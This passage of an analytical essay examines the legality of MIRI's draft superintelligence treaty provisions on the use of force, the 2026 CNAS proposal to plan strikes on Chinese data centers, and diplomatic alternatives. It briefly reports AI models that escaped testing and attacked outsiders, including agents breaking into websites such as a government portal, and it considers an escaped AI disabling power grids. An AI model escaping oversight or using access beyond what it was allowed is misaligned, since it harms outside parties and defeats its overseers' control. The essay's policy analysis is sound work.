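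MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the article both as authorizing members to act and as acknowledging a right that states already have. If states already have the right, the treaty adds only limits on how they use it. If they do not, the treaty would have to create the right, which a reference to Article 51 cannot do.

A member could act on "credible evidence" that any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, was working toward ASI or imminently intended to. It would not have to prove the developer's intent, because the treaty's definitions require members to assume that any unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at ASI. This avoids the argument over intent that followed Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor, because computing power is easier to measure than a government's plans.

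The draft treaty sets a very low threshold for an attack. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the permitted computing power, and none of them was close to superintelligence. MIRI chose a cautious limit because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous system. A cautious limit is sensible as a rule that states accept for themselves, but it is much harder to defend as grounds for bombing a country that never accepted it. However, the treaty also requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out an attack on a plainly harmless model.

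The most serious weakness is that the attacking state may judge the evidence itself. That state could first ask the suspected state for an explanation, which a member would have to give within five days. It could also request an inspection, and if the council agreed, the suspected member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The November paper expresses the hope that these deadlines are short enough for governments to wait, but concedes that no agreement can stop a state from acting on its own view of its safety. Even so, the treaty could require a government to request an inspection before attacking another member. Without such a rule, a government as sure of its intelligence as the United States was about Iraq in 2003 could attack without requesting one.

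Force is supposed to be a last resort, so members should normally begin with measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Trying these first would help show that the attacker had not simply been looking for an excuse. But members may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations." MIRI's main argument for acting early is that ASI could arrive with little warning, so a government could describe almost any case as time-sensitive.

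### Limits on what the attacker could do

*Article XII* lists cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and disabling or destroying AI hardware and the facilities that directly support it. It does not mention killing leaders or researchers, but the listed measures are only examples, and it does not expressly exclude others. A state that kept to the listed measures would look more sincere than the United States and Israel did in 2026, when their war over Iran's nuclear program began with the killing of the country's supreme leader.

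Members would have to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements." The rule of proportionality is stricter because it forbids excessive civilian harm even when the mission requires it. A treaty among some states cannot relax that rule for everyone else. A data center with no military use is also probably not a lawful target, and the draft does not address this problem.

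The article also bars members from using a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a government or pursuing wider military aims, and from occupying land permanently. These bans would rule out several actions that suggested pretext in earlier wars, but a member could still gain by weakening a competitor.

The treaty's main obligation deals with that advantage. A member that attacked would already have given up ASI and opened its chips to monitoring, so it could not use the attack to win the race. It would still benefit, because members could keep using their existing AI models. A country that was ahead would therefore keep much of its lead while the ban prevented others from catching up.

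The attacker would also have to publish a statement when it acted, or "as soon as security permits." The statement would explain the protective purpose, identify the activities and equipment targeted, and commit the attacker to stop under stated conditions. Publishing it would make it harder for a government to change its reasons later, as the American and British governments did over Iraq. The security exception could undermine this requirement in cases of secret sabotage such as Stuxnet, which no government has officially admitted.

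### Ending the attack and reviewing it

An attack must end when any one of three conditions is met: the treaty's institutions certify that the banned work has stopped, inspectors verify that the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or the attacker decides that the threat is over. Verifying the chips is the most practical test, since inspectors can count chips but cannot prove that nobody has kept a copy of the model weights. Certification is less dependable in the November version, because the United States and China can each veto decisions of the technical body that would probably issue it.

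Members also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, retaliate against it, or impose sanctions over it. The promise is meant to keep one strike from growing into a war, since a member that was struck would already have given up its right to hit back. But it covers only "measured" actions that follow the rules, and a government whose data center had just been destroyed would probably say the strike did not qualify. A target outside the treaty would not be bound by the promise and could claim self-defense against the attacker.

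Finally, the council reviews every action. If it finds that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can order extra monitoring of the attacker, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. The threat of losing its own chips could deter a state from acting on weak evidence. But the draft does not provide compensation for the victim. The review also comes only after the damage, whereas Buchanan and Keohane would have the attacker present its evidence to the Security Council before attacking.

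In the book version, the attacker would have at most one vote out of 15, but the November version requires decisions by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

### Can a treaty license force against a state outside it?

MIRI wants the ban to cover every country because a partial one would not last. The November paper estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban on others, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

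The legal case for using force between members is fairly good, because a state may consent to foreign military action on its own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000, allows the Union to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the Union's member governments decide on such action together, whereas the AI treaty would let each member decide alone.

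Cyprus shows the danger of leaving that decision to each state. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's constitutional order, and each could act alone with the "sole aim" of restoring it. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers. The coup collapsed within days, but in August Turkey seized more than a third of the island, and its troops remain there. Lawyers still dispute whether the treaty allowed military force.

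Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules, a treaty cannot create obligations for a state without that state's consent. *Article XII* refers to outsiders acting "in violation of" its limits, but those limits do not bind states that have not accepted them. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it does not oblige them to disarm.

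The draft would require a withdrawing country to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It would still allow others to attack that country afterward if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. The November paper compares this to the UN sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, and its decisions bind all UN members, including those that have left other treaties.

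The UN Charter also limits what members of the AI treaty can promise one another, because under Article 103 a state's Charter obligations prevail over those under any other treaty. All the likely members have accepted the Charter's ban on force, which protects countries outside the AI treaty as well as those inside it. They could agree not to call an attack aggression, but that would not change their obligations to the target.

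If Article XII authorized aggression, it could also void the whole treaty, including the limits on training and the inspections. The ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that states cannot override by agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it is void, and they cannot save it by removing the offending part. A court would probably try to avoid this by reading the article as permitting only self-defense that was already lawful, which would give members no new right to attack outsiders.

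Existing arms-control treaties avoid the problem. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, and the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for referring serious cases to the UN. The precedents in the November paper are mostly things states have done, such as Stuxnet, the 1998 American and British bombing of Iraq, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. They show that governments sometimes use force against weapons programs, but not that the law allows it.

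### Who is the attacker if nobody controls the AI?

Self-defense requires an armed attack, and an attack normally has an attacker. A government that planned to use ASI to conquer its neighbors would be the attacker once its attack was imminent. But MIRI mainly fears an AI that nobody controls, in which case the developer would intend no harm and would probably be among the first victims.

An accident is hard to classify as an armed attack. In a 2003 case about attacks on shipping in the Persian Gulf, the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran had aimed specifically at the United States. This suggests that intention matters, although the case did not involve a technology that its makers had lost control of.

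The AI itself might count as the attacker. Since 2001, many governments have accepted self-defense against armed groups that no state directs. The United States and some others also claim a right to strike such groups inside a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. By analogy, a state might claim a right to attack a data center from which an escaped AI was shutting down power grids, if the host government could not stop it. Many states reject the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, and it would justify force only once the AI was attacking or about to attack. MIRI wants to act before a superintelligence exists, because it expects that people could not defeat one.

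A state that let a dangerous project continue might still be breaking the law, since a government may not knowingly allow its territory to be used to harm other countries. In the leading case, sea mines off Albania badly damaged two British warships in 1946 and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. But the Court also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the remaining mines without permission. On this reasoning, other countries could demand that a reckless ASI project stop and could respond with measures short of force, but they could not send in their own forces to remove the danger.

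### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity, the excuse based on a grave and imminent peril, does not require an attacker. The nearest precedent is Britain's response to an oil spill in March 1967, when the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested, and the UN's International Law Commission later cited the episode as an example of necessity.

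The *Torrey Canyon* is a poor comparison because it was a wreck at sea that was already leaking oil, while a data center stands on another state's territory, has people working in it and may never cause the feared disaster. A state pleading necessity must also not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state, and many governments would consider a national AI program such an interest.

The plea cannot excuse aggression, but lawyers disagree about whether it might excuse force too limited to count as aggression. Belgium raised the argument before the International Court of Justice in 1999 to defend NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but the Court found that it had no jurisdiction and never ruled on the point. The attacker might still owe compensation even if the plea succeeded.

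The AI treaty could make the plea somewhat stronger. A country that had stopped its own ASI research could more easily answer the charge that it had helped to create the danger, and it could show that it had tried inspections and sanctions first. It would still need better evidence of the peril than a training run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Going to the Security Council

Security Council authorization would avoid most of these difficulties. The Council does not have to identify an attacker, and it can permit force against a state that has joined no AI treaty. It has also made rules for every country before, as in 2004, when it required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists.

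The veto is usually the obstacle to Security Council approval, but the November version assumes that the United States and China already agree. In that case, they could probably get the Council's approval for action against most countries, provided that Britain, France and Russia did not object. A right to act without the Council would matter mainly when one of those three protected the target, when there was no time for a vote, or when the target was a permanent member. The last case is the most dangerous because all five permanent members have nuclear weapons.

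*Article XII* lists an appeal to the Council as only one of several steps that could come before force. A stricter draft could require the appeal whenever there was time. Members would act somewhat more slowly, but other states would accept an attack far more readily if it followed a Council vote.

### Would shared fear make force rare?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect members would seldom need to use force. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a government that understood the danger would want to join the ban out of fear for its own survival, and that a leader who disagreed would still hesitate to defy the United States, China, Russia and other powers that believed their lives were at stake. MIRI adds that frightened states might attack ASI projects even without a treaty, and that a treaty would reduce that risk by giving them inspections and a way to settle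 disputes.

The game-theory paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports part of this argument, finding that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, depending mainly on how bad losing control of ASI would be. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government values winning the race at 100, being dominated by a rival at −100, losing control of ASI at −1,000 no matter who builds it, and a world without ASI at zero.

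If its rival has stopped and the chance of losing control is 5 percent, building ASI is worth:

*0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45*

At a 10 percent chance, it is worth:

*0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 1,000 = −10*

The government would therefore race if the risk were 5 percent and stop if it were 10 percent, even if no one threatened it. But it would stop only if it trusted its rival to stop too. Suppose the rival keeps racing, the total risk stays at 10 percent, and each side would be equally likely to win if both raced. Racing is then worth −100 and stopping is worth −190, because a government that stopped would face the same risk and would certainly be dominated if the rival kept control of its AI. Inspections could keep both sides from racing by showing each that the other had stopped.

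In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt and high when states rely on threats of sabotage. These ratings are their own judgment, and the low rating assumes that states have already agreed to halt. The November paper acknowledges that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept such a treaty.

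The example also shows how the hope that force would rarely be needed could fail. A government that put the risk at 5 percent would want to race, while one that put it at 10 percent would want to stop the first. Both could be careful and honest, since experts disagree by far more than that. The first government would see the treaty as a threat from countries that had used their own forecast to make a law for everyone.

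Countries could also object to who made the rules. Under the November version, American and Chinese inspectors would approve medium-sized training runs in every member country, and only members could own large clusters of AI chips. A forum commenter responding to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* had already warned of "GPU imperialism," referring to the chips used to train AI. India has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than 50 years because it considers the treaty discriminatory, and many countries could make the same complaint about this one.

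The complaint is only partly fair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while MIRI's drafts would ban ASI for everyone, including the United States and China. But those two countries would start with the best models and most of the chips, and under the November version they could change the rules together without anyone else's consent. The book version, with its elected council seats and assembly, would give smaller states better reason to believe that the ban was meant to protect them, but it would give the United States and China less reason to sign.

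## The 2026 proposal to plan for strikes on Chinese data centers

Without a treaty on superintelligence, the United States and China would each have to decide alone whether to attack the other's AI program. In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, proposed that the US government start working out how it would decide. His proposal appears in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) on how AGI could affect competition between the two countries. CNAS is a Washington think tank that often advises the government on defense and China. Within about a week, news sites said that Stokes wanted to bomb Chinese data centers.

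### What Stokes recommended

Only one of Stokes's nine recommendations deals directly with stopping China. He wants the government to hold a scenario exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from developing AGI. Officials would consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and kinetic attacks. They would also work out which sites to hit, which weapons to use, and how likely a strike would be to start a general war.

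Stokes describes several ways a "laggard state" could act against a country that was ahead. It could sabotage that country's systems by sending people in or by hacking, and he thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The last option he describes is bombing. He says conventional munitions can destroy a data center, but he calls kinetic attack "the most dangerous" option, in a passage that TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes. He adds that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

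Beyond recommending an exercise, he thinks Washington should consider strikes if a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI first, including preventive strikes before the system exists. At an online event on September 3, he said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action, according to the Chinese-language news site Huaqiao. That recommendation assumes that some intelligence would be enough to justify a strike.

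Stokes's own analysis gives two reasons to doubt that such a strike would be worthwhile. First, he does not think AGI would automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and it might fail. Second, he doubts that China is racing for AGI as American companies are. He calls China's approach a "messy and still-developing mix." AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but Stokes thinks it may never become the main goal of Chinese AI developers.

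An exercise could still be useful, since governments plan for many wars they do not expect to fight, and officials might learn that a strike would not work. The disadvantage of proposing one in public is that Chinese planners, who also read American think tank reports, are likely to see it.

### The headlines

TechRadar's headline presented "Bomb Chinese data centers" as Stokes's advice. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, was closer to what Stokes had written, but both Wilkins and TechRadar wrongly reported that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists to examine the consequences, and he makes no judgment about whether or when anyone will build it.

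The stronger version of the story then appeared in a public database of AI incidents and hazards run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that describes the strikes as a recommendation. A notice on the page warns that the database's entries do not represent the OECD's official views.

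The UN Charter forbids threatening an attack, which is legally different from planning one. A private think tank also cannot threaten force on behalf of the United States. The Huaqiao commentary is hostile to Stokes but acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a government decision. It argues that discussing such strikes openly still does harm by worsening relations between the United States and China.

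### Reactions in China and elsewhere

The harshest response came from Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and described the proposal as an extreme form of American "tech-hegemony." The newspaper also stressed CNAS's close ties to the U.S. government. The think tank's founders include Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House.

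The charge of terrorism is weak, because the purpose of a strike would be to disable computers, not to terrorize a population. A better objection is that a data center with no military use is probably not a lawful target. The charge of hegemony has more support, because Stokes also wants to keep American technology from helping China's AI development. A strike would therefore be the most violent part of a wider effort to stay ahead.

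Global Times also misread Stokes's remark at the September event about working backward "from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. He was comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which officials had to understand technically before they could make policy about them.

The newspaper's best argument is that if other states adopted the same reasoning, any government could label another country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat, and no country's infrastructure would be safe. Luban made a similar objection to a general right of preventive war.

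The Chinese government does not appear to have responded officially to Stokes's report, but it did respond to related American statements that month. On September 9 the Commerce Ministry rejected American claims that Chinese companies had improperly trained their models on the outputs of American ones, and accused Washington of pursuing "technological hegemony," according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry offered Washington talks on an equal basis and threatened countermeasures if it used the issue as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

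Chinese researchers have said little in public about strikes. Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute attributed such talk to American anxiety, according to a report carried by the Chinese portal Sina. CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has argued more generally that the worst AI risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. That argument could support cooperation, but it could also support the claim that a dangerous Chinese project is a legitimate concern for every country.

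In the United States, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called attacking data centers over how China might someday use them "the height of recklessness."

No third country's government appears to have commented on the proposal. A few weeks before it, Greminger (2026), the director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy in Switzerland, objected in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* to treating AI as a race that one country must win. *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to create an AI cooperation organization based in Shanghai. Joining commits a government to little, and the signatories may mainly want access to Chinese technology. But if they got it, they would have an obvious interest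 in the safety of the data centers that provided it.

### The symmetry objection

TechRadar asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centers if the United States could justify bombing Chinese ones. The question is a serious one because the usual argument for a strike does not depend on who makes it:

1. A rival is about to reach AGI first.
2. A country with AGI could dominate one without it.
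3. The country left behind would then be unable to defend itself.
4. It may therefore attack while it still can.

This argument currently helps China more than the United States, because the United States is ahead. According to Huaqiao, Stokes cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States leads in advanced models by months. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese models are just as capable as American ones by some measures.

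Such a small lead makes an American strike harder to defend. If a country cannot gain lasting dominance by reaching AGI a few months early, the United States could survive coming second and would have no need to attack. If a few months are enough, China already faces the danger that is supposed to justify an American attack.

American efforts to widen the lead would strengthen China's version of the argument. Anthropic, a leading American developer, argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by enforcing export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. It writes that such a lead would help American efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety, but that the opportunity to secure it may not last long. A Chinese official could conclude that China was also running out of time to prevent American dominance.

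Chinese leaders may not be so alarmed, and Mueller thinks they might prefer to copy American advances. The objection holds either way, because it is about what the argument would permit, not what China is likely to do.

Supporters of MAIM can accept the symmetry, since they want both countries to be able to sabotage each other. Someone who defends an American strike but would condemn a Chinese one has to identify a relevant difference between the two countries. A third state would accept that difference only if it could check the claim without simply trusting one side.

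### Regime type

The most common reply is that AGI would be safer if a democracy controlled it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world," according to The Korea Times. He was arguing for restricting chip sales to China, not for using force, and he said that slowing AI down worldwide would require China's cooperation. China's Foreign Ministry replied that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt efforts to govern AI.

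The reply is somewhat persuasive. American courts, elections and newspapers can restrain a president, while Xi Jinping faces no comparable restraint in China. The Chinese government censors its citizens and might use AGI to censor them much more effectively. Many neutral democracies would prefer a world led by the United States.

Their preference would not give them a reason to accept a bombing. A neutral government would care most about how each country treated foreigners, and whether a country holds elections is an imperfect guide to that. The United States, for example, attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026 without the Security Council's approval. A state that accepted American supremacy would also be relying on every future president. A rule that let democracies attack autocracies for making technical progress would alarm most of the UN's many autocracies. Even Feinstein and Slaughter, who wanted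 to act early against rulers facing no internal checks, did not apply their proposed duty to China.

### Safety record

A neutral state might find safety a fairer basis for comparison, because an evaluator could apply the same tests to both countries' models. If Chinese developers were much more likely to lose control of a powerful system, every other country would have reason to worry.

The public record does not clearly favor the United States. TechRadar pointed out that American companies' models have escaped testing and attacked outsiders. According to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including an Australian government portal, and similar reports about other laboratories followed. TechRadar went too far in saying that this has happened in only one country, since Chinese companies might have had undisclosed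 incidents.

American analysts have concerns about Chinese models too. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarizes a study by Stokes's colleague Daniel Remler, who examined security weaknesses in China's most advanced systems. Remler wants policymakers to measure how dangerous those systems are in absolute terms instead of asking who is ahead. His approach would improve the argument, because an absolute standard stays the same when the lead changes. The standard would also have to apply to American systems, but no independent body yet has the access to test both countries' most advanced models. Until one does, a neutral state would be comparing incidents one side reports with incidents the other may be hiding.

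### Intentions

The United States could also say it would not use AGI to conquer anyone. It had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. That is real evidence of restraint, although the early arsenal was small and a lead in AGI might last longer.

President Trump has made the claim harder to believe. Greminger quotes him as saying in July 2026 that "America's goal must be to dominate the future," and in September Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins." He may have meant only economic success, but a Chinese planner could not be sure. China's assurances are open to similar doubt. Xi has called for a global system of AI governance, but his government has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force.

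Evidence of a particular planned attack could break the symmetry between Washington and Beijing. If intelligence showed that Beijing was preparing to use a new AI system in an invasion of Taiwan, a neutral state could distinguish that from ordinary research, and it could apply the same test to an attack planned by Washington. But the case for force would then rest much more on the invasion plans than on any Chinese lead in AI, and it would become stronger as the invasion came closer.

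### What remains untried

Even a state with a good cause may go to war only as a last resort. Its government must first make a serious attempt at the promising alternatives, though not every conceivable one, and several promising ones remain.

Stokes himself recommends one of them, which is for the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China reaches AGI first. He defends the theft by pointing to China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property, though he admits that American intelligence agencies have not been organized for this kind of spying for decades. Stealing the technology could reduce China's advantage without killing anyone. But it would also give a second country a dangerous system, which would make matters worse if the main fear was losing control of it.

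#### Demonstrating restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that fear an American lead. Under the proposed strategy, Washington would give rivals good reason to believe that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it became able to. Patell and Guest present this mainly as a way to protect the United States from attack by a frightened rival.

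They describe two ways to make the commitment credible. One is costly signaling, in which a government makes a sacrifice that an aggressive government would avoid, or stakes something it would lose by breaking its word. A public promise works this way if breaking it would damage the country's reputation. The other is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that would make it very hard or impossible to dominate a rival later. The nearer-term measures they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and changing who can authorize use of the most powerful systems. Some of the stronger guarantees would need technology that does not exist.

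Reassurance works best when the rival is already uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40 percent chance that AI can give any country decisive power. If it can, they see a 50 percent chance that the United States will get there first, and if that happens, a 50 percent chance that it will use this power to destroy their state. The total risk is:

*0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10*

If American measures halved the last figure, the risk would fall to 5 percent, and a Chinese government that would attack at a risk of 8 percent or more would hold back. But if that government were certain that decisive power was possible and that the United States would get it, the same measures would lower the risk from 50 to 25 percent, and it would still attack. These invented numbers illustrate why Patell and Guest think restraint could work in realistic conditions but would probably fail in the most extreme ones.

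The main weakness is the commitment problem, which a large lead in AI would make worse. A loss of reputation that would deter the United States from breaking a promise to China now might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger than all others. American intentions could also change because new leaders took office or because domination became more tempting as it became more feasible. American voters might not punish a president for breaking the promise.

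Patell and Guest write for a United States that is ahead in AI, but Washington could ask China for similar commitments and would have to offer its own in return. If it had neither asked for nor offered such commitments, it would find it hard to argue that only force could protect it from a Chinese lead.

#### Riding out a rival's AGI

Frelinger and Mueller rely less on trust. Their AGI Rideout strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War. They would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is to avoid disaster whoever gets ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it, and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible.

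This strategy directly addresses the claim that a country left behind could not defend itself. If the United States could withstand for some months the worst that a Chinese AGI made possible, it would have time to catch up. The strategy is much less useful against an ASI that escapes its developers, because protected data centers and better defenses might not stop it, and the strategy does not slow development. A government that feared losing control of AI more than losing the race would need a different strategy.

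#### The talks with China

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In September, negotiators from both countries discussed AI during trade consultations and called the talks constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, the leaders agreed at the White House to create an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

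On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would warn each other directly of serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He called this a dialogue on "superintelligence," which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, not only ASI. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

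If an American model escaped and damaged Chinese networks, a quick warning through a working alert channel might prevent war by persuading Beijing that the damage was accidental. But a week after Bessent's speech, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after one (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

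The talks' larger weakness is that they have produced no limits on AI development and no inspections. An alert channel for accidents would not let either government know how close the other was to AGI, or assure it about what would happen afterward. The two countries also still disagree over American restrictions on advanced chips. They expect their leaders to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

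A supporter of planning for strikes could reply that negotiations take years and a breakthrough might come in weeks, but that is a reason to negotiate before an emergency. So far Washington has resisted the kind of agreement that would help most. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI. If his government later bombed a Chinese data center, it could not credibly tell the Security Council that diplomacy had failed to limit China's program, because it had refused to accept limits on the American program.
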